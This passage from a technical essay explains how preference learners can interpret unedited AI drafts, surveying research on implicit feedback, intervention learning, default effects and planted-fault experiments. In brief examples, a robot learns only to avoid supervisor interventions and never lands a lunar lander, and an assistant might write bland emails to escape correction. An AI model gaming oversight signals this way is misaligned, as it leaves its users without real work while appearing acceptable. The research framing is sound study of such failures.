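The training methods described so far don't estimate how likely a user was to correct a fault. A learner that does can treat an unedited name as stronger evidence of approval than an unedited stiff tone, if users are more likely to correct a wrong name. Researchers in several fields have built such models, mostly for robots, search engines and chatbots, and most can be adapted to drafts.

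### Doing nothing as a choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats many kinds of human feedback to a robot as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody lists the options. For example, a person watching a robot can switch it off, which leaves it where it is, or do nothing, which lets it carry on with its plan. Doing nothing is therefore some evidence that the person prefers the plan to stopping the robot.

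People don't always pick the best option, so Jeon and colleagues assume that the chance of picking an option rises exponentially with its reward:

P(option) ∝ exp(reward/*t*)

As before, *t* measures how erratic the person is. When the user can only keep a passage or edit it, this becomes the earlier formula for whether a user fixes a noticed fault.

The basic model counts only the reward of the outcome. For a draft, it compares the old text with the new text as if editing took no effort. In a footnote, Jeon and colleagues suggest that the model could also include the person's effort. For editing, that means subtracting the effort *c* from the reward of the edit.

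The table shows how much this matters for the project manager's email by comparing a manager who dislikes each passage by *g* with one who likes it by the same amount. It uses *t* = 2 and the invented gains and efforts from before.

| Passage left alone | *g* | *c* | Odds of approval multiply by, ignoring effort | Odds of approval multiply by, including effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 10 | 1 | 148 | 91 |
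| Greeting | 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Paragraph order | 6 | 8 | 20 | 1.4 |
| Formal tone | 7 | 15 | 33 | 1.02 |

If changing the tone took no effort, a manager who disliked the tone would leave it unchanged 3% of the time, and one who liked it 97% of the time. With the effort included, the figures are 98% and almost 100%, so an unchanged tone barely distinguishes the two managers.

Over many emails, a learner that ignores effort can get the preference backwards. Suppose the manager dislikes the tone by 7 but leaves it alone 98% of the time. Without *c* in the model, the only value of *g* that fits is −8, which means the manager likes the stiff tone. The estimate is off by 15, the effort that the model left out, and more emails won't shrink the error. Assuming the manager is more erratic doesn't help, because a model without effort predicts that people fix a fault they dislike at least half the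 time, however large *t* is.

Jeon and colleagues present the exponential rule as a model of satisficing. They show that it makes the fewest other assumptions if all we know is how far a person's average reward falls short of the best possible. But a user who stops at "good enough" leaves the same small faults in every draft, whereas the exponential rule predicts that this user will fix even a tiny fault about half the time if fixing it takes no effort.

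The model also depends on knowing which options the person had. Jeon and colleagues warn that when the options aren't listed, a learner may guess them wrongly. A manager who never noticed the paragraph order didn't choose it over another. If the chance of noticing is 0.2, as assumed earlier, the factor for the order falls from 1.4 to 1.06.

### Choosing how to object

Writing assistants often let users object in several ways, such as retyping a sentence, telling the assistant to rewrite it, pressing a button that changes the tone, or discarding the draft. Jeon and colleagues call the choice between kinds of feedback the "meta-choice". In their model, a person first picks a kind of feedback and then a particular response of that kind, and both choices are evidence of what the person wants.

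They tested the idea on a simulated robot that had to cross a grid to a goal without touching lava. A simulated person could correct its path or switch it off. In one layout, every possible correction led through lava, so the best response was to switch the robot off. A learner that took account of the corrections the person hadn't made became more confident that lava was bad. In another layout, the best response was a correction, and the learner inferred from the unused off switch that reaching the goal mattered. In both cases, this learner did better on new grids than one that ignored the person's choice between correcting the robot and switching it off.

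For the email, a "make it friendlier" button would make the meta-choice informative. At the low effort assumed earlier for such a button, leaving the tone alone multiplies the odds of approval by 21 instead of 1.02. But the manager has to know about the button, and if there is an even chance that they don't, the factor drops to 1.9.

Jeon and colleagues found a similar risk in their simulation. When the simulated person picked the kind of feedback at random, a learner that assumed a deliberate choice formed badly mistaken beliefs and performed poorly. When the person did choose deliberately, misjudging how deliberate the choice was did much less harm to the learner's beliefs. The researchers suggest dropping the assumption of deliberate choice for people who choose poorly, and they limit it to feedback that people use on purpose to communicate with the robot. Someone who edits an email only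 to get it sent may be using a tool out of habit.

The same model can help a learner decide what kind of feedback to request. In another grid experiment, demonstrations of the right behaviour were most informative at first, and choices between two alternatives became more useful once the learner knew roughly what the person wanted. If the manager will almost never correct a tone by hand, asking them to choose between two versions of a sentence could reveal more than months of unedited emails.

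### Learning only from changes

A learner can also avoid interpreting silence. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, assume only that the user's version is somewhat better than the system's, and not that it is the best possible. Applied to emails, their basic algorithm would score a text on features such as its friendliness and how early the request comes, each with its own weight. It offers the text with the highest score and then updates the weights:

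new weights = old weights + features of the final text − features of the draft

If the user changes nothing, the features cancel and the weights stay the same. Any feature that an edit leaves unchanged also cancels, so if the manager fixes only the greeting, the algorithm learns nothing about paragraph order.

The assumption about edits is easier to defend than one about unedited text. Shivaswamy and Joachims checked the first assumption with records of 16 students who had used Google to answer questions. They moved every result a student had clicked to the top of the list, then compared the old and new lists using rankings by five assessors. The new list was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. For most of the rest, the list didn't change because the student had clicked only the top result or nothing. The researchers note that an algorithm can easily detect and exclude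 these cases.

Ignoring silence limits what the method can promise. Let α be the share of the available improvement that an edit is supposed to achieve, and let ξ be the amount by which the edit falls short of that share. After *T* rounds, the average loss compared with the best possible text is at most

(average ξ)/α + *K*/(α√*T*)

where *K* is a constant that depends on the features and the user's true preferences. The second term shrinks as the user edits more drafts, but the first need not.

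Suppose the gains in the email example measure the loss from each fault. The first email's four faults add up to a loss of 25, and the manager recovers 12 of that by correcting the name and the greeting. The assistant gets these two right in later drafts, which leaves a loss of 13 in each, and the manager changes nothing. Each of those emails falls short by 13α and so contributes 13 to the first term. The guarantee therefore still holds if the assistant repeats the other two faults forever.

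Occasional corrections restore the guarantee, because another version of it uses the user's average improvement. If the manager fixes the tone in 2% of emails, α is 0.02 for that fault and there is no shortfall. But the second term is 50 times as large as it would be if the manager always fixed the tone. Since that term shrinks with the square root of *T*, guaranteeing the same result takes 2,500 times as many emails. This is a worst case, and one correction might be enough in practice if no other edit has pushed the weight for tone the other way.

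### What silence means to different trainers

*Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) studies how people train virtual agents with reward and punishment. Some dog trainers give many treats and few punishments, so a withheld treat is a sign that the dog did something wrong. If a trainer only punishes, getting no response is a sign that the dog did something right.

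The researchers classified 227 training sessions from two online studies. In 125 sessions, the trainer usually rewarded correct actions but ignored wrong ones. In 93, the trainer usually responded to both. The trainer mainly punished wrong actions and ignored correct ones in only six sessions, and rarely responded to anything in three.

In their model, a trainer first judges whether an action is correct, sometimes wrongly, and then decides whether to respond. Suppose trainers misjudge 5% of actions. If a trainer stays silent on 10% of the actions they judge correct and 90% of those they judge incorrect, silence divides the odds that an action was correct by about six. For a trainer with the opposite habits, silence multiplies the odds by about six.

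*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin et al., 2014) reports that two algorithms based on this idea learned a simple task faster than algorithms that treated feedback as numerical scores. The approach can also infer a trainer's habits during training, so the learner doesn't need this information in advance.

People who edit drafts mostly resemble the six trainers who punished, because they change what they dislike and usually have no way to praise a sentence. A learner that assumed editors shared the trainers' most common habit would treat unedited text as disapproval.

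The two steps in the model of Loftin and colleagues match the two factors in *a*, noticing a fault and acting on it. However, the model uses one error rate both for mistaking wrong actions for correct ones and for mistaking correct actions for wrong ones. The manager in the example overlooks a bad paragraph order 80% of the time. With a single error rate, the manager would also judge 80% of good orders to be bad, so leaving an order alone would count as evidence against it. A model of editing needs separate rates for missing a fault and for seeing one that isn't there. Those rates should also differ between names, order and tone, because one person can be careful about some kinds of fault and miss others.

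### Robots that nobody stops

In some robotics research, a person supervises a robot and intervenes only when it behaves badly. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) cites Spencer and colleagues (2020) for the idea that the person's decision to intervene or not directly signals which behaviour is unacceptable. On this view, behaviour that the person allows to continue is acceptable, but not necessarily the best possible.

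Many kinds of behaviour can be good enough to avoid an intervention. In one simulation, a supervisor stopped a lunar lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF, a method that learned only to avoid interventions, never landed the craft. It kept the lander away from the ground, so the supervisor had no reason to stop it.

Pronovost and colleagues conclude that interventions alone do not fully specify a task. In most of their experiments, the simulated supervisor intervened only if the robot's action was worse than the best one by more than a set amount. This resembles the threshold rule for editing, where the effort of making the edit sets the threshold. A higher threshold lets more bad behaviour pass without intervention. An assistant that learned only to avoid edits could similarly write short, bland emails that contain little to correct.

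Their own method, RIFT, also penalizes the robot for moving away from its original behaviour. It landed the lunar lander successfully. Its advantage over RLIF was largest when interventions revealed little and the original behaviour was already good. But RIFT barely improved a robot that had previously learned only from the intervention signal and succeeded almost half the time. For the same reason, staying close to an assistant's original behaviour might keep the emails complete, but it wouldn't fix a stiff tone that was part of that behaviour.

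Real supervisors don't seem to judge each action separately. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, in 24 training runs. The quality of the robot's current action was nearly the same whether or not people intervened. People tended to intervene after a period in which the robot had stopped making progress or had regressed.

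The researchers then built a simulated supervisor that was more likely to intervene when progress stalled. Tests with this supervisor ranked six learning methods in the same order as tests with real people. Tests with a simulated supervisor that reacted to single bad actions matched that order less closely. The comparison was small, but it is direct evidence against treating each moment without an intervention as a separate approval.

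If people edit in a similar way, whether a sentence survives depends partly on what comes before it. The manager might tolerate three stiff sentences and rewrite the fourth because the stiffness has become annoying, even if the fourth is no worse. A learner that judged each sentence separately would treat the first three as approved, but it would do better to lower its confidence that they were approved after seeing the rewrite. The same could apply to a manager who tolerates the tone for two weeks and then rewrites a whole email. This is only an analogy, because the user reads a finished draft instead of watching a task unfold.

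Q-OIL, the learning method that Teegavarapu and colleagues propose, gives the robot a bonus for the actions people take when they intervene, but keeps that bonus from spreading to the steps just before the intervention. Otherwise, the robot could learn to repeat whatever made the person step in. A preference learner can make a similar mistake if it treats a heavily edited email as a good example and gives full credit to the text the user happened to leave unedited.

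### Separating preference from the tendency to act

In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose ImplicitRM, which learns from whether people copy a chatbot's answers and comes close to what a learner needs for drafts. They assume that a user copies an answer only if they like it and are inclined to act. Someone might copy a useful fact into a document but have no reason to copy an enjoyable chat. ImplicitRM therefore trains one model to predict whether users like an answer and another to predict how likely they are to act.

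Copying is a sign of approval, while editing is a sign of disapproval, so the method has to be reversed for drafts. Let *d* be the chance that a user disapproves of a passage, before the learner knows whether they edited it. If *d* is 0.3 and *a* is 0.5, there are four cases:

| User's opinion | Would the user correct a fault here? | Share of passages | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproves | Yes | 15% | Edited |
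| Disapproves | No | 15% | Untouched |
| Approves | Yes | 35% | Untouched |
| Approves | No | 35% | Untouched |

As in the first example with these numbers, the user disapproves of 18% of the untouched passages (15 out of every 85). In general, the chance that the user disapproves of an untouched passage is

*d*(1 − *a*)/(1 − *da*)

This is the earlier odds formula written as a probability. ImplicitRM adds a way to train with it. Reversed for edits, the method repeats three steps:

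1. Estimate *d* and *a* for each passage from the text.
2. Set a target for *d*. For an edited passage, the target is 1. For an untouched passage, it is the result of the formula.
3. Adjust the model of *d* towards these targets, and adjust the model of *a* in the same way.

Suppose the current estimate of *d* is 0.3 for both a name and the tone, and the user edits neither. If *a* is 0.9 for the name, the name's target is 0.04, and its estimate falls sharply. If *a* is 0.01 for the tone, the tone's target is 0.298, and its estimate barely changes.

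Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased, meaning that on average it gives the same training signal as knowing what users really think. The proof assumes that the estimated probabilities of the four cases are correct, but edits alone can't establish that. They show only how often users edit, which is *d* × *a*. If users edit 15% of passages of a certain kind, at least three explanations fit equally well:

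| Chance of disapproval *d* | Correction probability *a* | Chance that the user disapproves of an untouched passage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 18% |
| 0.75 | 0.2 | 71% |

If the learner starts with any of these pairs, the three training steps will, on average, leave the pair unchanged. Choosing between the pairs requires other evidence about *a*, such as an experiment with planted faults.

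Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three datasets of rated chatbot answers. They simplified the true ratings to good or bad, and the table shows how much of the variation in these ratings each method's predictions explained.

| Dataset | Treating uncopied answers as disliked | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 12% | 28% | 31% |
| UltraFeedback | 15% | 48% | 52% |
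| PKU-SafeRLHF | 55% | 75% | 79% |

The best competing methods also allow for users who like an answer but don't copy it, so they share most of ImplicitRM's improvement over the simplest method. Allowing for this mattered most when users rarely copied answers. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over the simplest method was about 65 percentage points when users copied 10% of the answers they liked, and 10 points when they copied 90%.

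The researchers also used the learned preferences to train language models to refuse harmful requests. One model scored 0.93 on the safety test HarmBench when trained with ImplicitRM, and 0.84 when the training treated uncopied answers as disliked. Another AI model judged the answers.

In these experiments, Wang and colleagues simulated the copying from the ratings instead of observing real users. The chance of acting depended only on whether an answer counted as good, so every good answer was equally likely to be copied. The equivalent for drafts would be a manager who is as likely to fix a stiff tone as a wrong name. The results support correcting for silence in general, but they don't show that the method can learn which faults people tend to leave alone.

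ImplicitRM also assumes that people copy only answers they like, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that users sometimes click by mistake. The equivalent assumption for drafts is that people edit only text they dislike, which the translation studies contradict. For untouched passages, the earlier version of the odds formula that includes *b*, the chance of editing approved text, accounts for such edits. But if people sometimes edit text they approve of, an edit doesn't prove disapproval. With *d* = 0.3, *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.1, the user disapproved of only 68% of the passages they edited, so the target for those passages should be 0.68 instead of 1.

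### When skipped edits mislead a learner

Misra and colleagues base their theory on the "balance equation", an assumption about how users' edits relate to the ideal text:

*q*(*y′* | *x*, *y*)/*q*(*y* | *x*, *y′*) = π\*(*y′* | *x*)/π\*(*y* | *x*)

Here *q*(*y′* | *x*, *y*) is the chance that a user who receives draft *y* for request *x* changes it to *y′*, and π\* is the chance that an ideal assistant would write a given text. If the ideal assistant would write one version four times as often as another, users must be four times as likely to change the second version into the first as the first into the second.

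Suppose the ideal assistant would write friendly emails 80% of the time and formal ones 20%. The equation holds if the manager changes 40% of formal drafts to friendly ones and 10% of friendly drafts to formal ones, because 80/20 and 40/10 both equal 4.

If the manager then skips half of all edits at random, the rates fall to 20% and 5%, but the ratio is still 4. Skipping edits at one rate for all texts leaves the equation intact. (The definition of π\* also involves the expected edit distance, which halves too, so a scaling constant in that definition has to halve with it.)

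Random skipping only slows a learner that compares drafts with final texts, because it halves the number of comparisons without changing the proportion that favour each version. With skipping, a learner that imitates the final texts also ends up further from the ideal, and more data can't correct this. If every draft is formal, 40% of the final emails are friendly without skipping and 20% with it, compared with the ideal 80%. With repeated rounds of editing and retraining, the share of friendly emails reaches 70% after three rounds without skipping and 69% after seven rounds with it.

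A fixed effort threshold is more harmful because it blocks some edits and not others. Suppose the ideal assistant would include a paragraph of background in 80% of emails. If editing took no effort, the manager would add the paragraph to 40% of the drafts that lacked it and delete it from 10% of those that had it. If the manager won't make any edit that takes longer than 30 seconds, the deletion rate stays at 10% because deleting a paragraph takes a few seconds, but the addition rate falls to zero because writing one takes longer. The ratio of the addition rate to the deletion rate is then 0 instead of 4, so the balance equation no longer holds. Every comparison favours leaving the background out, and more data will make the learner more confident in the wrong conclusion.

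A threshold can block both edits when they take the same effort. If the manager never changes the tone in either direction, both chances are zero, and the balance equation, multiplied out to avoid dividing by zero, technically holds as 0 = 0. But Misra and colleagues also assume that a user always has some chance of turning a draft into the best possible text, which is no longer true here. The learner therefore gets no evidence about the tone, whether misleading or useful.

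Misra and colleagues give an example to show that their assumptions can hold. Every change in the example has the same edit distance, so it leaves out the differences in effort that cause the problem with the background paragraph.

If effort makes some edits rarer without eliminating them, a learner can correct for this by giving more weight to the edits that effort reduces most. Suppose the manager would add the paragraph 40% of the time and delete it 10% of the time if editing took no effort, but effort leads them to skip 90% of the additions and 10% of the deletions. They then add it 4% of the time and delete it 9% of the time. Dividing these rates by the shares of edits that remain, 0.1 and 0.9, recovers the original 40% and 10%.

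However, each addition then counts as ten, so a few unusual edits can have a large effect. Wang and colleagues tested a method of this kind. On HelpSteer, it explained 6% of the variation, compared with 12% for treating all uncopied answers as disliked, but it did slightly better than that approach on the other two datasets.

### Weighting the text that users keep

A simpler approach is to reduce the weight of kept text. The learner gives full weight to text the user typed and multiplies the weight of each kept passage by *a*, the estimated probability that the user would have corrected a fault in it. If the user would certainly have fixed a fault, *a* is 1 and the passage counts as much as typed text. If the user would never have fixed it, *a* is 0 and the learner ignores the passage rather than treating it as disliked.

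The table applies this rule to an email in which the manager left all four features unchanged. The chances of acting come from the effort model, and the chance of noticing the greeting is also invented.

| Feature left alone | Chance of noticing | Chance of acting | Weight *a* | Chance of disapproval, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 4% |
| Greeting | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 16% |
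| Paragraph order | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 29% |
| Formal tone | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 30% |

The same unedited words can need several weights. "Marta has finished the budget" is evidence about both the name and the tone, but the manager checks the name much more reliably. A learner that stores written descriptions of preferences can weight each description separately, while a learner that trains on the words themselves has to give each word a single weight. The cautious choice is then the lowest weight among the features that matter.

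These weights are for predicting whether the manager approves of the text now. To predict what the manager would have wanted before seeing the draft, the learner should use *a*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the chance that the draft changed the manager's mind.

Weighting makes a large difference for faults that users rarely fix. In the earlier example, the imitation learner was trained on 98 stiff emails and two friendly ones, although the manager wanted every email to be friendly. With *a* = 0.02, the 98 stiff emails have a combined weight of about 2, equal to that of the two friendly ones. The learner no longer has strong evidence for a stiff tone, but it still underestimates how much the manager wants a friendly one, because it counts each kept email as a small approval.

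A more exact rule also multiplies each weight by the chance that the user approves of the kept passage, which is one minus the result of the formula with *d* and *a*. If *a* is 0.02 and the manager edits the tone in 2% of emails, *d* must be 1. The kept emails then have zero weight, so the learner correctly infers that the manager wants every email to be friendly.

Both rules can go wrong if the estimate of *a* is poor. If the learner uses the simple rule with *a* = 0.5 for the tone, the 98 stiff emails outweigh the two friendly ones by 49 to 2. The estimate can also be too low. Suppose a careful manager prefers formal emails, corrects every tone they dislike, and makes two exceptions. If the learner assumes that *a* is 0.02 for this manager, the two exceptions will count for about as much as the other 98 emails.

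Underestimating *a* is usually the safer mistake. If the learner underestimates *a* for the careful manager and makes the emails too friendly, the manager will change them back, which gives the learner evidence of its error. If it overestimates *a* for a manager who tolerates a stiff tone, the emails will stay stiff and the manager will rarely correct them.

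## Experiments that separate approval from inaction

The edit rate is the product of the disapproval rate and *a*, the chance that a user corrects text they dislike, so even a very long record of edits isn't enough to distinguish a contented user from a passive one. Suppose two managers each change the greeting in 18% of their drafts. The contented manager dislikes 20% of the greetings and corrects 90% of those (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18). The passive manager dislikes 90% and corrects 20% of those (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18).

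Their logs look the same, but the contented manager dislikes about 2% of the greetings left untouched, and the passive manager dislikes about 88%.

Every model that discounts acceptance has this problem, including ImplicitRM, the method of Wang and colleagues. One solution is to assume a value for *a*, for instance from the effort model. Weaker assumptions may not be enough. For example, if we assume that a manager's taste stays the same all day, and the edit rate falls from 18% in the morning to 9% in the afternoon, we can infer that *a* has halved, but not whether it fell from 0.9 to 0.45 or from 0.2 to 0.1. The other solution is to collect different data, by changing something about the draft or by asking the user.

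### Assigning drafts at random

Economists have the same difficulty with defaults, because people who keep a default may prefer it or may just not have acted. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) offers a method for addressing this in choices between two options.

For example, an assistant with many users tosses a coin for each user to decide whether to draft a formal or an informal greeting. Of the users who get a formal greeting, 80% keep it and 20% make it informal. Of those who get an informal greeting, 50% make it formal.

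Users who change the greeting would presumably have sent the same one whichever draft they got. Because of the coin toss, the two groups should have similar tastes, so about 50% of all users would send a formal greeting either way and 20% an informal one. Of the 70% who choose consistently, 71% (50 out of 70) prefer a formal greeting.

The other 30% keep whichever greeting the draft uses, so their choices don't reveal which they prefer. The share of all users who prefer formal greetings is therefore between 50%, if none of them do, and 80%, if all of them do.

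The method needs four assumptions:

- Chance alone decides who gets which draft.
- The draft doesn't change which greeting a user prefers.
- Users who would send the same greeting either way do prefer it.
- Nobody moves against the default. That is, no user would send a formal greeting only when the draft is informal, and an informal one only when the draft is formal.

The last assumption could fail if some users distrust AI drafts and rewrite any greeting they are given. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* reports weak evidence of such behaviour. People who believed they could recognize AI writing tended to edit it more, but the effect was not robust once the researchers accounted for confidence and readability.

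Without that assumption, the range for all users widens to 30%–100%. The low end is possible if 30% of users always send a formal greeting, 50% follow the draft and 20% do the opposite, and everyone in the last two groups prefers informal greetings. Then 70% of users would prefer an informal greeting, although at least half would send a formal one whichever draft they got.

Random drafts can also reveal *a* if users who prefer formal greetings and users who prefer informal ones are equally likely to correct a greeting they dislike. In that case, *a* equals the share of users who choose consistently, which is 0.7, and 71% of all users prefer formal greetings. The learner can then calculate that 11% of untouched formal greetings went to users who wanted an informal one, and that 43% of untouched informal greetings went to users who wanted a formal one.

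Equal correction rates are plausible for a greeting, which takes about as long to change in either direction, but much less plausible for a paragraph of background, which is quicker to delete than to write. The range of 50% to 80% doesn't depend on the rates being equal.

Persuasion is harder to deal with, because users persuaded by the draft would look exactly like users who tolerate it. The method assumes that drafts don't change preferences, but reading a formal greeting might make some users prefer it. If persuasion works equally well in both directions, the 0.7 is *a*(1 − *s*), the weight for what users wanted before they saw the draft. It doesn't show how much of the draft's influence is tolerance and how much is persuasion.

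To study a single manager, the assistant would toss the coin for each email instead of each user. The 70% would then be the share of emails in which the manager ends up with the same greeting either way. This works only if the draft of one email doesn't affect how the manager edits the next, but a manager might well start checking greetings more closely once they begin to vary.

### What pension and savings defaults show

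Goldin and Reck tried their method on 9,887 employees of a large American health care and insurance firm. In April 1998, the firm stopped asking new employees to sign up for its pension plan and began enrolling them unless they opted out. Enrolment was 49% under the old policy and 86% under the new one. The firm did not assign the policies at random, so the comparison is valid only if people hired before and after the change were alike.

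By the same calculation as for the greetings, 63% of employees chose consistently, and 78% of those preferred to enrol. The share of all employees who preferred to enrol was between 49% and 86%.

To narrow that range, the researchers had to make an assumption about the employees who followed the default. When they assumed that these employees had the same preferences as consistent employees of similar pay, age, sex and race, they estimated that 71% of them preferred to enrol. When they assumed instead that people follow a default because little is at stake for them, the estimate fell to 56%. The estimate for all employees fell only from 75% to 69%. This is a problem for preference learning, because the preferences of people who follow the default are the most important ones to infer.

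One result suggests that the method finds real preferences. Employees could keep the firm's contributions only after two years, and the groups whose consistent members most often preferred to enrol were also the most likely to stay that long.

People who follow defaults can differ from those who don't, and different defaults can sway different people. In the pension data, the best-paid employees were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than the worst-paid. *Different defaults affect different groups differently* describes a survey experiment in the Netherlands that randomly varied the default for pension contributions. Making either a three-year suspension or a three-year doubling of contributions the default raised the share choosing that option by 22 percentage points. But the suspension default most affected people with low incomes and high pension entitlements,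 while the doubling default most affected patient people who don't procrastinate, especially impulsive ones. A learner's estimate of how readily a manager accepts formal greetings therefore may not apply to long paragraphs.

Defaults can also change what people want. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, randomly assigned 949 employees of an Afghan phone company to save either 5% or none of their salary by default. The 5% default raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as a 50% match on employees' savings. The researchers assigned the defaults by open lottery, so employees had little reason to take them as advice.

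After six months, the researchers ended the financial incentives and asked every employee to decide whether to keep saving. Participation was 25% higher among those who had started with the 5% default. This could reflect habit or something the employees had learned about saving. An assistant that has drafted formal greetings for months may likewise have changed the user's taste it is trying to measure, so random drafts are most useful early on.

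### Changing only the effort of an edit

Making edits easier would also help tell the two managers apart. The contented manager dislikes only 20% of the greetings, so this can't raise their edit rate much above 18%, while the passive manager's rate could rise to 90%. Suppose the assistant offers a one-click alternative on a random half of the drafts, and the manager edits 60% of the greetings in that half. If the manager changes only greetings they dislike, they must dislike at least 60% of them.

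If the rate stays at 18%, the result is harder to interpret. The manager could be content with the greetings, or could be passive because they don't notice them, in which case easier editing makes no difference.

Goldin and Reck call this kind of variation a "decision quality instrument". It has to make people more likely to act on their preferences without changing what those preferences are. Combined with random drafts, it can narrow the range of possible preferences, as these invented numbers show:

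| How users change the greeting | Keep a formal draft | Make an informal draft formal | Choose consistently | Share of all users who prefer formal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By typing | 80% | 50% | 70% | 50–80% |
| With one click | 75% | 60% | 85% | 60–75% |

The one-click option makes another 15% of users choose consistently. The share who always send a formal greeting rises by 10 points, so two thirds of these newly consistent users prefer formal greetings. That is close to the 71% among users who were already consistent, which makes it more plausible that the 15% who still choose inconsistently have similar tastes.

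Experimenters can't easily change editing effort without changing something else. A button marked "make it friendlier" saves typing, but also draws attention to the tone and suggests that it is too stiff. A cleaner test would show everyone the same button. For half of the drafts, the button would rewrite the text immediately, and for the other half it would only open the text for editing.

The experiment also has to reduce the kind of effort that keeps users from editing. The Afghan employees could change their savings rate by calling or texting the human resources department, and most understood how the account worked, yet the default still had a large effect. Blumenstock and colleagues tried to draw attention to the choice with text messages and financial surveys, but these led to little switching. Only a financial consultation led to much more, and the part most closely associated with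 switching helped employees calculate what they would save at different rates. If the manager keeps the paragraph order because it is hard to work out a better one, making paragraphs easier to drag will reveal little about whether the manager approves of it.

Researchers can vary the reward for editing instead of the effort it takes. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* reports experiments in which 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote product pitches, with access to an AI assistant assigned at random. Among writers with access, those rewarded for originality kept less of the AI's text word for word than those rewarded for technical quality, though they still used the assistant. How much text people keep therefore depends on what they are rewarded for. But the reward for originality also gave writers a reason to want different text, so the experiments don't isolate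 their willingness to edit.

### Planting known faults

If the assistant plants a wrong name in some drafts, the share of those names that the manager corrects directly estimates *a* for names. Of 20 planted faults, the contented manager would correct about 18 and the passive manager about four. The physicians who reviewed replies to patients in effect took this test, and their correction rates were 25% to 35%.

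Estimates based on few planted faults are imprecise. Suppose a manager corrects 20 out of 50 planted faults and edits 18% of ordinary passages of the same kind. The best estimate of *a* is 0.4, which implies that the manager dislikes 45% of such passages and 33% of those left untouched. But the 95% confidence interval for *a* runs from about 0.28 to 0.54. As *a* rises across that interval, the estimated share of untouched passages that the manager dislikes falls from 58% to 19%.

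The estimate applies to ordinary drafts only if the planted faults are as noticeable and annoying as the natural ones, and if the manager is certain to object to them. It is safe to assume that the manager would object to "Martin" in place of "Marta", but not to a formal tone, because the manager's opinion of the tone is not yet known. The assistant could instead reintroduce something the manager has often corrected, such as "Dear Ms Shah", and measure how often the manager corrects it again.

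Planting too many faults would put the user on guard and make *a* look higher than it is. The planted material also needs checking. *Think Before You Accept*, an experiment on AI suggestions, used a language model to write both sound and deliberately flawed advice. A review of 152 suggestions found that all the flawed ones contained the intended flaw, but five of the supposedly sound ones also had problems. Rejecting one of those five would have looked like a mistake in the data.

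Planting faults in real work raises ethical problems. A missed error could mislead Priya, who never agreed to take part, or injure a patient if the work is done in a clinic. A user who discovers the practice may also stop trusting the assistant. The safest approach is to use practice drafts that nobody will send. In real emails, the assistant should plant only harmless faults, get the user's agreement in advance, and restore the correct text before the email is sent. But users may check less carefully if they know the software will repair planted faults, or more carefully if they know the faults exist, so consent can change *a*.

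*Think Before You Accept* avoided most of these risks by using an ungraded class exercise. The flawed suggestions gave students something to discuss afterwards, and the researchers never collected identifying information. A university review board approved the use of the data for research after the course had ended.

### Asking about untouched passages

The most direct remedy is to pick untouched passages at random and ask the user about them. If the assistant asked each manager about 20 untouched greetings, the contented manager would probably object to one at most, and the passive manager to 17 or 18. Less extreme cases need more questions. If a user dislikes 30% of untouched passages, estimating that share to within ten percentage points takes about 80 answers.

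The paragraphs users are asked about must be chosen at random, because users who volunteer comments will mostly mention faults they have noticed. The question "Are you happy with this paragraph?" invites a yes, while showing an alternative beside the paragraph gives the user something to compare it with. Asking whether a text sounds like the user also has limits. The people who edited AI drafts for Baumler and colleagues would mostly have said yes, but their answers would have revealed little about how they write on their own.

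*Bsmooth* (Gonçalves and Jagadish, 2016) compared accepted defaults with explicit answers and found them quite similar. The study concerned software that searches a film database and has to guess what each search term means. "Tom Hanks", for example, could be an actor, a character or part of a title. Online workers, paid ten cents a time, judged 62 search terms. For each term, ten workers chose one or more meanings from a list of five with nothing selected in advance. Another ten saw the same list with the software's best guess already selected, and could accept it or choose a different meaning.

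When the software preselected a meaning, support for it rose by about 5 percentage points on average. For "Angelina Jolie", support was 80% with preselection and 71% without. The researchers then made the software's worst guess the default, to see whether people would accept an obviously bad answer, and the average difference was again about 5 points. If hardly anyone would have chosen those bad answers unprompted, *a* was about 0.95, and accepting a default multiplied the odds that the worker agreed with it by about 20.

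This is evidence for trusting acceptance, especially as people paid ten cents a task have an incentive to hurry. It isn't conclusive even for that task. The difference varied a lot between terms, with a standard deviation of 13 points for the software's best guesses. Workers without a default could also choose several meanings, which makes the two sets of shares harder to compare.

The task also removed most of the reasons, other than approval, that people leave drafts alone. Workers had one question to answer, could see every alternative, and could change the answer with a click. The study suggests that a learner can trust acceptance as a sign of approval when a writing assistant offers a clear choice between two greetings, but it gives much less support for reading approval into an unchanged paragraph order.

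### Requiring a decision and a reason

An assistant can also refuse to treat silence as an answer and make the user decide. *Think Before You Accept* (September 2026) tested this with students on a data science course at an American university. They had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for a data analysis, after which GPT-4.1, a language model, gave each of them eight suggestions for improving it. Four were sound. The other four had these flaws:

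- a made-up or misapplied theory with invented references
- an irrelevant source of data
- an illogical interpretation of possible results
- a structure that put the main hypothesis after a long background section

All eight suggestions appeared together, with a note that AI-generated content can include mistakes. The researchers randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion, and another 64 to do the same and write a brief reason for every decision.

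| | Decision only | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Acceptance multiplies the odds that a suggestion is sound by | 1.2 | 2.1 |

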